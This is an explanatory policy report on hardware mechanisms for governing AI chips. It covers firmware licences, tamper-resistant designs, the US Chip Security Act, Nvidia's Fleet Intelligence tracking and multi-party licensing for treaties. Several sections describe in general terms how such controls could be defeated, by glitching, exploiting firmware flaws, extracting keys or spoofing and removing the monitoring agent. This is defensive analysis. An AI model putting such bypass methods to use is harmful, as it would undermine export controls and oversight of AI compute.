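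Under CNAS's staged plan, the less a regulator can rely on inspections, the closer the hardware has to come to being tamper-proof. Petrie and Aarne distinguish between covert and overt adversaries. A covert adversary wants to look compliant, so the risk of leaving evidence can deter them. An overt adversary doesn't care who finds out, so the chip has to disable itself before the adversary can use it.

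A government that had signed a treaty and wanted to remain a member would have to hide any tampering, but one running smuggled chips in a closed military site could break them open without consequences. The strictest standard therefore applies to the chips already in China, and firmware on existing hardware doesn't meet it.

### Will someone always find a bypass?

In an essay on the CNAS and RAND proposals, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) compares on-chip governance to the copy protection on films and games. A state could obtain many chips, extract the firmware and study it for flaws, or steal the source code from the developers' computers. Rohlf concludes that governments should assume an adversary will find and exploit any flaw.

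CNAS pointed to more encouraging precedents, such as the part of the iPhone that protects its keys, which has resisted attack fairly well. Rohlf accepts the example but doubts that it applies to AI chips, because an adversary would invest far more in defeating export controls than anyone has invested in unlocking a phone, and could also refuse repairs.

Rohlf leaves open the possibility that the idea could work, but the design would have to be nearly perfect, and the cost of defeating it would have to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. A system would fail the second condition if every chip shared a programming error, but might meet it if the attacker had to use custom equipment to extract a different key from each chip.

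Ansari replies that protection can be useful without being perfect. Companies and criminal groups will usually comply if cheating costs more. For states, Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors can make a large diversion of nuclear material hard to hide, even though they cannot physically stop a country from diverting it.

This reply is convincing in the case of a Malaysian cloud company that wants to keep buying Nvidia's chips and has to admit inspectors. It does little to answer Rohlf where inspectors can't go, because nobody will see the evidence. Only the difficulty of the attack matters there, and a shared firmware flaw can remove almost all of it. On today's chips, a firmware licence would probably delay a determined state for an unknown length of time and be a stronger barrier to everyone else.

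Rohlf also argues that the controls offer no protection unless every powerful GPU has them, because an adversary will use the others. That seems too strong, because unrestricted chips would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. But the objection applies to anyone who already has enough unrestricted chips for the job.

### Three ways to strengthen the hardware

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes replacing the single licence check, which an attacker could target, with thousands of security blocks. Each block generates its own nonce, checks a licence issued for that nonce, and counts down its own allowance. It also does a small but necessary job, such as directing data left or right, and stops when the allowance reaches zero. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

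An attacker would have to defeat the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. Suppose, for illustration, that a voltage glitch defeats any one block 99.9% of the time and that the blocks fail independently. The chance of defeating all 10,000 blocks at once would then be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

The blocks wouldn't be independent if they shared a design error, since one attack could then defeat them all. The proposal therefore mixes several designs, including some that use different cryptography or none. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for glitch detectors and other defences. But even if each block were four times as large, 10,000 of them would take up only about 2% of the chip. The main design also needs only a public key to check signatures, so it stores no secret key that an attacker could steal by measuring its power use.

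Running such chips could be more of a problem, because every block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. So after a power failure, a cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need a billion licences.

**Guarantee processors.** Petrie and Aarne propose adding a small, separate processor that monitors the AI chip and controls whether it can keep running, with both inside a sealed enclosure. Because this processor can be much simpler than a GPU, its designers could publish the whole design for outsiders to check. For extra assurance, three processors from different manufacturers could run the same checks and decide by majority vote.

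In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. Ansari notes that nobody has published measurements of how much this would slow the chip, and that an attacker would again have a single target. The enclosure therefore has to be very secure. If it detects an intrusion, it can erase the secret keys or permanently disable the chip.

Similar enclosures already protect small devices that store cryptographic keys, such as those used by banks. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under the US standard, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. AI chips give off far more heat than these devices, so the enclosure would have to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in. If the enclosure responded to tampering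 by destroying the chip, a false alarm would be expensive.

A tamper-evident housing, which only records interference, is easier to build than one that reacts to it, as it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Inspectors could use seals and cameras like those that monitor nuclear material, and most data centres already have cameras. Some Cold War seals could be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to do this to a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing. Technicians would still need to open housings to replace failed parts, so the operator and inspectors would have to agree on how to record legitimate repairs.

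| | Embedded off-switches | Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Tamper-evident housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it protect existing chips? | No | Possibly, in a weaker form | Yes |
| Does it work without inspectors? | Yes | Yes, if it disables the chip | No |
| Main weakness | A design error shared by the blocks | One target, plus heat and possible slowdown | Depends on visits and honest repair records |

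Of the three, only a housing would clearly help the firmware proposals soon. It could discourage voltage glitches and devices like the one used in TEE.fail, because the attacker would have to open the housing first. An operator could still exploit a software flaw over an ordinary connection without leaving a mark on a seal.

### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

AI models can now search large programs for flaws much faster than human researchers. In the cost model above, this mainly reduces *F*, the cost of finding a software flaw. If *F* fell from $5 million to $50,000, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $15 a chip instead of $510. Smaller groups could then attempt attacks that Rohlf expected only from states.

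The maker can run the same search first, with the advantage of having the source code. But it can repair only code that can be updated. The start-up code in an H100 cannot be changed after the chip leaves the factory, and attackers can keep examining it with better models each year. For chips still in design, the maker can search and repair the start-up code before manufacture, which gives the defender a clearer advantage.

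AI also greatly reduces the work of proving that code is correct. In a machine-checked proof, a computer verifies every step of an argument that a program meets a stated requirement for all possible inputs. Such proofs used to take specialists years, so companies reserved them for small and critical programs. *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?*, Conference Intel's summary of a 2025 talk by Nvidia engineers, reports that they had proved the correctness of a separation kernel in the company's newer chips, which keeps programs on the same processor apart. They had also added hardware protection against glitches.

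A licence check is a good candidate for the same kind of proof because it is short and its requirements are easy to state. The maker could prove, for example, that the allowance never rises without a valid signature. A regulator could check the proof by computer without trusting whoever wrote it, but would also need evidence that the proved code was the code on the chip.

A proof covers only the properties that someone specified. AMD's engineers could have proved that their program computed AES-CMAC perfectly, and EntrySign would still have worked because AES-CMAC was the wrong function for the job. A proof also assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly, which a voltage glitch can prevent, and it cannot stop someone from stealing a signing key. Cheaper proofs could remove many of the flaws that an attacker can exploit on every chip at almost no extra cost, but most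 physical attacks would still work.

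## What do laws and chip makers require so far?

In early December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. Nvidia had just told some foreign cloud companies that they must run its tracking software. Both measures deal with where chips are, and neither would switch a chip off.

### The Chip Security Act in Congress

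Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Act in May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the House version with Bill Foster, a Democrat, and six others. The original wording, quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location checks.

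The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The bill tracker wtfvote.us, in *Chip Security Act*, lists that vote as the latest action on the standalone bill. Its supporters turned to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. By November the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

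Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text had changed little in the negotiations. Congress still had to publish and pass the final bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

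### What the Act would require

In June, Huizenga submitted a detailed proposed amendment to the House's defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers data-centre AI chips, and products containing them, that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Each would need a "chip security mechanism" that lets officials reliably verify whether it has been illegally diverted. The rules could be stricter for some regions or companies.

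If the president signed that text on 31 December 2026, the Commerce Department would have to recommend mechanisms to Congress by 29 July 2027 and propose regulations by 27 September. The final rule would be due by the end of 2027.

The term "mechanism" is broad. The department could accept:

- regular inspections or stock counts at the approved site
- regular written statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the department trusts, that it can account for all its chips
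- location checks that time a chip's signed replies to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The bill calls the written statements "attestations", but a company makes them, not a chip.

Each method would leave a different gap. In CNAS's Malaysian case, a single inspection would have found nothing wrong. A weekly location check would have flagged the chips' removal within days, but it probably would not have shown where they went, because the smuggler could have kept them offline. Written statements suit a large US cloud company that runs its own foreign data centres, but they depend on the company's honesty and record-keeping.

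The text does not direct the department to require anything that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to require physical changes to hardware for location checks. Those checks would therefore have to run in software or firmware on the chips that makers already produce.

*The Chip Security Act*, published by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, describes the first clause as forbidding kill switches. The June wording is weaker, meaning only that the Act itself does not require kill switches. Another clause leaves the department's other export-control powers unchanged.

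Chips inside the United States are exempt. A smuggler could buy chips without a mechanism from a US dealer and ship them abroad, unless the maker had built one into every chip it sold. It is less clear whether chips already abroad need a mechanism. The requirement seems to apply when a chip changes hands or crosses a border, so an owner who keeps using old chips might not need one. But the department could still verify who owns an exported chip and where it is.

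It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide the information. This could be one of the Act's most useful parts for other kinds of governance, because attestation, licences and random inspections all work much better if the regulator has a complete list of chips.

The final rule could also require companies to tell the department if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be. This would include signs that someone had disabled or spoofed the mechanism.

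The Congressional Budget Office expected the committee's version of the bill to require ten more government employees and $12 million up to 2031. Its *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the added cost to companies that don't need an export licence below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for such mandates. With so few extra government staff, companies would presumably do most of the checking.

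The Act could lead to stronger requirements. Two years after it became law, and then every year for three years, the department would review possible improvements, including ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use. It would have to estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale, which is the most important question about the attacks on firmware and hardware. The department could then require improved mechanisms on exported chips. It could also recommend looser export rules for chips that have them, an incentive similar to the one it suggested in 2023. However, it could waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness.

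### Can chip makers do this?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He recalls that its representatives responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

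Foster's side has some independent support. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that engineers had demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s by 2025. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that these checks were the cheapest of the options in the bill. The article also cites MIT Technology Review's judgement that they are the hardest to evade. A cheap check would matter to a company with 100,000 chips in several countries, which would otherwise have to pay people to count them.

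Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that location checks are unreliable and would not work at scale. Some of this disagreement comes from different standards. It is clearly possible to build a check that confirms an honest operator's chips are in Malaysia, but much harder to build one that a well-funded smuggler cannot deceive, because the smuggler might extract the chip's signing key. The Act calls for "reliable verification" using techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, so the Commerce Department would have to decide how much deception a mechanism must withstand.

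The industry's objection became harder to defend on 30 November, when Nvidia itself made a tracking tool compulsory for some customers.

### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he will propose a stricter law in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before going online.

In early May 2025, Foster described to Reuters a bill that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for keeping unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill he co-sponsored later that month required location verification but not a licence check.

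| | Bill of May 2025 | Text of June 2026 | Foster's plan for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on each exported chip | A reliable way to detect diversion | A licence that each advanced chip verifies |
| Could inspections be enough? | No | Yes | No |
| Would an unlicensed chip stop? | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment | Not announced |

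Foster's plan is much closer to Petrie's offline licence than to the Chip Security Act. He has not said whether a chip would check a stored licence or contact a server, how long a licence would last, or whether the rule would cover chips already sold, which would need a firmware update.

The plan's chances are hard to judge. Democrats won control of the House in November, so Foster will be in the majority from January. He said the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed had increased support for chip security among his colleagues. Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia, is under US criminal investigation for suspected smuggling and says it complies with export law. But the Chip Security Act took more than a year and a half to get this far, and it avoids kill switches, which a licence law would depend on.

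### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, mainly to help customers manage large numbers of GPUs. Customers install an agent, a small monitoring program, on their servers. The agent sends readings to an online service that Nvidia runs, where customers can see them on a dashboard.

According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the agent collects:

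- power use, including short spikes, and signs of overheating
- how busy each GPU is, and how much data moves through its memory and its links to other GPUs
- driver versions and settings, to find servers that differ from the rest
- an inventory of the GPUs and their physical locations

The agent only reads this information and cannot change how a GPU behaves. On Blackwell and Rubin chips, the system also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the system supports Hopper chips without attestation, even though an H100 can produce attestation reports. An auditor checking Hopper chips therefore has to rely more on what the agent reports.

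Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia estimated a GPU's location from the GPU's own readings and network delays. Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the tracking software. Enrolment was voluntary at first, but Nvidia later reportedly required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, which get preferred access to its chips.

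On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence to verify their chips' identity and location for US government audits. The rule could affect Australia's IREN and the Dutch company Nebius, according to Moran (2026), *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*. Nvidia will also continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

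CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, these would make up less than 2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, even if each were as powerful as four H100s.

### What happens if the agent goes silent?

The Fleet Intelligence agent is ordinary software on the host computer. An operator can remove it without touching the GPU's firmware, and can also alter it because Nvidia publishes its code. An altered agent couldn't forge a Blackwell chip's signed attestation report, but it might send false readings of temperature or use. Whether it could also send a false location depends on how Nvidia confirms locations during audits, which the company has not explained.

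If the agent stops reporting, the GPUs keep working at full speed. Nvidia can ask the customer for an explanation, visit the site or refuse to sell it more chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what the penalties are. Nvidia has not given a starting date either.

Missing reports from a chip are also weak evidence of smuggling. Suppose a cloud company has 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each, and 1% of the servers are under repair on a typical day. About 100 GPUs would then fail to report for innocent reasons, and a smuggler could remove 100 more before the total looked very unusual. An auditor would have to track individual chips and ask about any that had not reported for several weeks.

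As with firmware updates, the threat of losing future supplies would matter to a neocloud but not to a smuggler who has already moved the chips to China.

Fleet Intelligence also can't show who is renting a chip. A GPU in Malaysia would report the same location whether its customer was in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. The Commerce Department's rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November, addresses that problem, and Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide.

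### Other makers and China

The Chip Security Act would apply to AMD and other chip designers as well as Nvidia, because it defines covered chips by their export classification. It would not make TSMC responsible for chips that TSMC only manufactures.

For commercial reasons, other makers developed related features such as Google's remote verification and Intel's discontinued metered licences. AMD's MI200 update tool includes a rollback option, which a governance update would need to prevent.

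China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged tracking and shutdown features in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The summons set no technical standard for AI chips.

### Reporting, recording and restricting

Nvidia now requires a limited form of attestation from some of its customers. This is the first of the three functions that a firmware update could add. The Chip Security Act would add a legal duty, but a company might meet it through inspections, without any report from the chip.

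| Function | Chip Security Act, if it passes | Nvidia's rule of 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Some proof that nobody has diverted the chip | Identity and location, from neoclouds outside the US |
| Record | A possible government list of chips and their users, but no log of their work | The agent collects usage data, but the rule's stated purpose is to verify identity and location |
| Restrict | Not required | Not required |

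Neither measure requires a protected usage meter or an operating licence. A neocloud can comply with Nvidia's rule by installing the agent on its servers, without changing its GPU firmware.

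## Who should hold the power to switch chips off?

The operating licences that Foster plans to propose would let whoever signs them stop other people's chips. Supporters want a government, or several governments together, to have this power, while Nvidia and other critics say nobody should have it.

### The case for an off-switch

A stolen chip that needs licences is worth little, because the thief can't renew them. The power to refuse licences could also help a government that has honestly lost track of some chips. Other countries may suspect it of hiding them in a secret data centre, and it has no easy way to prove otherwise. In *Part III* of their series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest refusing licences to the missing chips. The chips would soon stop working, so nobody would need to find them.

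Offline licences appeal to exporters because a government could attach conditions to a chip sale instead of banning it. CNAS argues that the United States applies its chip controls so broadly because it can't tell who is using a chip after export, so harmless customers lose access along with dangerous ones. The controls also have to keep widening, because better algorithms let developers train a given model with less computing power. The Commerce Department could approve a sale to a hospital in a restricted country, then stop renewing the licence if the chips turned up in a weapons laboratory. CNAS recommends promising chipmakers that future restrictions won't apply to chips with an agreed set of security features.

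Governments that fear advanced AI also want a way to halt its development. Petrie suggests that regulators could withhold licences if a new model proved to have very dangerous abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Enforcement measures would range from sanctions and visa bans to disrupting a forbidden project. Refusing licences would be milder than sabotage and would act directly on the chips.

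### The case against

An attack on a licensing office could eventually stop every chip that depends on it, not just those in one data centre, whether the attacker destroyed the keys or just kept the office offline for long enough. Nvidia calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), which lists machines that use its GPUs, from MRI scanners and air-traffic systems to casino machines and games consoles. Many of these machines don't contain the data-centre chips that licensing proposals cover, and Aarne and Petrie would restrict only specialised AI chips. But a hospital that uses an AI service in a distant data centre would still lose that service if the chips there stopped.

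A government could also abuse the power deliberately. During a trade dispute, Washington could delay an ally's licence renewals without announcing a sanction. At home, a government could refuse licences to a newspaper or an opposition party that ran its own servers. Aarne and Petrie accept that licences for individual chips would give governments substantially more power over individual users.

Buyers have little evidence of how likely a future US government would be to switch off their chips, so they have to guess. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, a column in India's *Business Standard*, reports no widely documented case in which a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel has acknowledged remotely disabling customers' chips over an export violation. Suppose a foreign cloud company has a cluster of 100,000 chips, which may have cost $3 billion, and puts the risk of losing its licences at 2%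 a year. Over five years, that risk comes to almost 10%. The company would want a discount, or a supplier in another country.

An off-switch might lead some buyers to choose a Chinese supplier instead. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that badly calibrated chip rules could erode the trust that US dominance of the industry depends on. CNAS makes a similar point about today's export controls, which give foreign firms a reason to remove American companies from their supply chains. An off-switch could therefore let US chip makers sell to some customers whom a ban would exclude, but drive away others who can already buy freely.

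**Property and law.** A buyer who knows about a licence requirement before the sale can refuse the deal or negotiate the price. Someone who bought an H100 in 2023 had no such choice. Petrie proposes compelling owners to install the update but doesn't settle whether that would be legal. In the United States, owners might argue that disabling their chips amounts to taking their property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The government would probably reply that it was only regulating a dangerous use. The US government also claims that its export rules still apply when a chip is resold abroad, but a Malaysian court might not order a Malaysian company to install American firmware.

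A maker could avoid the argument by slipping the licence check into a routine security update. Customers who found out might sue, and many would start refusing updates, which would leave their chips open to ordinary attacks.

Owners would also need a way to appeal. A court normally hears both sides before it orders someone to stop using their property, whereas a chip halts as soon as its licence runs out. A regulator could tell the owner that it will not renew a licence several weeks before the licence expires, and let an independent tribunal extend it during an appeal. Several weeks might be too long to wait if there were an urgent safety threat.

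### China, Nvidia and the word "backdoor"

According to Fortune (2025), China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip and demanded documents and an explanation of "backdoor safety risks". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections.

That evening, an Nvidia spokesperson told a Chinese newspaper that the company's chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that Chinese law does not usually treat a summons as a penalty. The commercial damage came instead from official notices. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, especially for government or national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges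 Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Beijing may also have wanted to help Chinese chip makers, so the notices don't show how seriously it took the suspected backdoor.

In its August statement, Nvidia said that its chips do not have kill switches and never should. It accepts optional software that the customer controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature, but compares a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

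Its main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls, but the government kept a way to obtain the keys. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law says that an AT&T researcher revealed a major design flaw in 1994 and that only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

Supporters of on-chip governance reply that a disclosed, narrow mechanism differs from a secret one. CNAS also condemns the Clipper chip, and contrasts it with the part of the iPhone that protects its keys and blocks unapproved system software. It argues that well-designed mechanisms need neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors.

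This reply is convincing about secrecy and privacy. An operator could read the rules of a published licence check and plan for renewals. The check also wouldn't give the regulator access to the operator's data, unlike the Clipper chip's backdoor, which existed to provide such access. Nvidia itself sells software that stops some programs after 24 hours without a licence, so it evidently accepts that a disclosed restriction can be legitimate if the customer agrees to it.

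Publishing the switch-off mechanism would not answer much of Nvidia's objection. The Clipper chip's critics knew from the start that the government would have access, and they still opposed it. An office that signs every licence is a single point of failure, even if it works openly.

It is also hard to guarantee that a mechanism will stay narrow. A check that only stops unlicensed chips could be updated to also block particular AI models or report on users. If each licence required the latest firmware, operators would have to accept that update to keep using their chips.

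Some replies to Nvidia don't defend an off-switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to the Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches, and Transformer notes that timing-based location checks don't require a kill switch. These points help the Act but wouldn't help Foster's licence plan. Transformer also suggests that Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as the same commercial problem, because either could lead foreign customers to stop trusting the company.

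A government could abuse its off-switch even if it had disclosed the switch and so deceived no one. Preventing that abuse depends on who can sign licences and firmware.

### Taking the decision away from the maker

Petrie would have the regulator sign licences and the chip maker only deliver them. A maker that decided who got a licence would have a conflict of interest, because refusing a customer could bring it bad publicity. This way, the maker can't approve a licence by mistake or as a favour, and the regulator doesn't have to run a worldwide delivery service. The extra step adds little delay, since the maker only forwards files.

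The maker could still bypass the regulator. It signs the firmware that contains the regulator's public key, so it could issue a version with a different key or no licence check. It could also delay delivering licences, though these files are small enough for the regulator to send itself.

Separating the two roles does not restrain the regulator, which can still refuse anyone it chooses. Restraining the regulator requires someone else to share the decision.

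### Requiring several signatures

Suppose *n* organisations hold licensing keys and a chip accepts any licence that *k* of them have signed. A thief then needs *k* keys to forge a licence. To stop a chip, *n* − *k* + 1 of the organisations have to refuse. With three holders, the choices are:

| Signatures required | Keys a thief needs | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Chance of a delay if each holder is unavailable 1% of the time |
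|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.0001% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 3% |

The number of keys needed to issue a licence and the number of refusals needed to block one always add up to *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of key holders. For a fixed number of holders, a rule that makes forgery harder therefore makes it easier for a few of them to block a licence. Requiring two of three keys is a reasonable compromise, and Petrie gives two-thirds as a possible threshold. One stolen key isn't enough to forge a licence, and one hostile or broken office can't stop anybody's chips. In an emergency, though, two offices have to agree to refuse, and the chips keep running while they argue.

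Adding keyholders can improve protection against both theft and shutdown. If each licence needs signatures from four of seven holders, a thief must steal four keys to issue one, and four holders must refuse to sign to shut chips down. However, more offices have to process every licence.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. The states could then disable someone's chips only if they all refused to sign, which would protect a small country from losing its chips over a quarrel with Washington. But any one of the states could also keep a dangerous project running, and a thief would need to steal only one state's key to forge signatures.

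The holders also have to be independent. If all three were agencies of the same government, its leader could order all three to refuse.

### Firmware that only treaty partners can change together

Sharing control over licences achieves little if one party can rewrite the firmware that checks them. In the treaty design that Aarne and Petrie describe, a chip accepts a firmware update only if all of a small group of major states have signed it. The factory installs the states' public keys during assembly. Each update expires after a set time, such as three months, and the chip then locks itself unless it has a newer one.

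If every state had to approve changes to the rules, no state alone could loosen them for its own chips or add one aimed at a rival. But even the state least worried about the risk would have to consent to a new restriction, and the technology could change before negotiations ended. Scher and colleagues prefer a council that starts with only the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to modify when fewer parties have to approve the change. Smaller states would have little say in such a council, but Aarne and Petrie suggest that they could act as a bloc with one shared signature.

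Deadlock would be more dangerous than delay. If the parties failed to agree on the next update, every chip would lock when the current one expired. A state that had secretly found a way to unlock its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the parties extend the current version. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public, then secretly extend the old version for some of its data centres. If two out of three had to sign, two states could threaten to withhold an extension unless the third met their demands. Attestation could help expose secret extensions, but a state could claim that the chips concerned had been lost in transit.

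A state that was behind in AI might welcome a veto because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, it could use one to make the leader slow down or share its technology. It might join a treaty that gave it a veto and reject one that didn't.

A firmware update can't fully convert existing Nvidia chips to this system, because their secure boot accepts firmware signed with Nvidia's key. New firmware could require signatures from China and the European Union before installing the next version. But if Nvidia signed a version without that requirement and an operator found a way to install it, the chip would still accept it at start-up.

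### Seeing every licence without being able to refuse one

Baker and colleagues outline a way for a country to keep the power to switch off its own chips while a foreign verifier monitors how it uses that power. A small set of the country's chips, all known to the verifier, would approve licence requests for the rest. The verifier would monitor all data going into or out of this set, for instance with a device on the network cable.

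If the country has declared 100,000 chips and the approving chips issue licences for 112,000 in one period, the verifier would know that 12,000 chips were missing from the declaration. It couldn't switch them off, but it could demand an inspection or stop complying with the agreement.

This prevents foreign coercion and avoids waiting for foreign signatures. It does not stop the country's own government from refusing licences to its opponents, or prevent violations that the government approves of. The approving chips would also be a target for sabotage, since without them the country would run out of licences. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping backups in highly secure places. The verifier would have to be able to check these too, or the country could use them to issue licences in secret.

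Giving up the power to halt a rival's chips might even make an agreement more stable. Aarne and Petrie model a treaty between two powers with three numbers. *W* is the value of winning an AI race, where keeping the treaty is worth 1. *D* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first to break the treaty wins. Breaking it is tempting if

*W* × (1 − *D*) × *p* > 1.

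With the example values *W* = 1.5 and *D* = 0.1, a state would be tempted to cheat only if *p* were above 0.74. Under a treaty based on monitoring, a state that caught its rival cheating could respond at once with its own unrestricted chips, so *p* might be 0.6 and the left side 0.81. If the treaty locked both sides' chips and one side found a bypass, the other side's chips would stay locked while it looked for a bypass of its own. That might raise *p* to 0.8 and the left side to 1.08, enough to make cheating worthwhile.

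The values of *p* in this comparison are illustrative. The model also treats losing the race as equal to a catastrophe, which may make cheating look less attractive than it is. Monitoring also has a weakness, because both sides could turn all their chips to forbidden work the day the treaty collapsed.

### Longer licences, backup keys and guaranteed uses

Longer licences reduce the harm from both accidents and abuse. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends making licences last long enough, perhaps several days, to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences by another route. If each licence lasted a month, a country that Washington had cut off would have up to a month to negotiate or find other chips, but a developer with a dangerous model could also keep using its chips for that long.

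*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also recommends backup keys, which prevent a fire or an attack on one site from stopping every chip. They don't slow down licensing, but each copy adds another place where thieves could try to steal a key.

Aarne and Petrie propose a further limit, which they compare to a bill of rights. Whatever the regulator decided, chips would always run any program in a small enough cluster, and might always run certain approved models. A hospital could then keep using an approved model during a political dispute. They expect this would be very hard to build into early versions. A chip would have to recognise the approved work and confirm that its cluster was small.

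### Why would a rival trust the firmware?

All of these restraints depend on the chip following the published rules. A Chinese operator can't confirm that Nvidia's closed firmware does this, and American officials would have the same problem with a Chinese chip that was supposed to report its own violations.

Publishing the code would let experts from both countries look for hidden commands. Each country could also compile the code itself and compare the resulting hash with the one in a chip's attestation report. This comparison would work only if the maker ensured that everyone who compiled the code got an identical file. Publication would also reveal some of the maker's trade secrets and make flaws easier for attackers to find.

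Careful reviewers of a design can still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for generating random numbers. They suggest that rival states design the security components together and make each other justify every choice. Open projects such as OpenTitan, a design for a root of trust, could be a starting point.

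Published code also can't reveal an extra circuit in the silicon, so inspectors would still need to take apart a random sample of chips. If they examined one chip in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered chips, and a 99% chance if the batch were 5,000. They would still have to recognise the alteration. Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning finished chips to customers at random, so that a spy agency that had altered a batch couldn't arrange to buy it or send it to a chosen victim.

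Rival countries that can't agree on one design could each supply a security processor, with the chip locking unless the two produce matching results. Neither country could then use a hidden flaw in its own processor to break the rules, because the other's results wouldn't match. But either country might be able to stop the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers.

Another approach does not rely on the AI chip's firmware. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a scheme that uses simple verification devices in each data centre and a jointly checked site for analysing confidential data. They think it could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues would keep such devices off the internet, partly so that a verifier couldn't send a sabotage command to many of them at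 once. Neither country would need the power to switch off the other's chips, though both would have to trust some small, purpose-built equipment.
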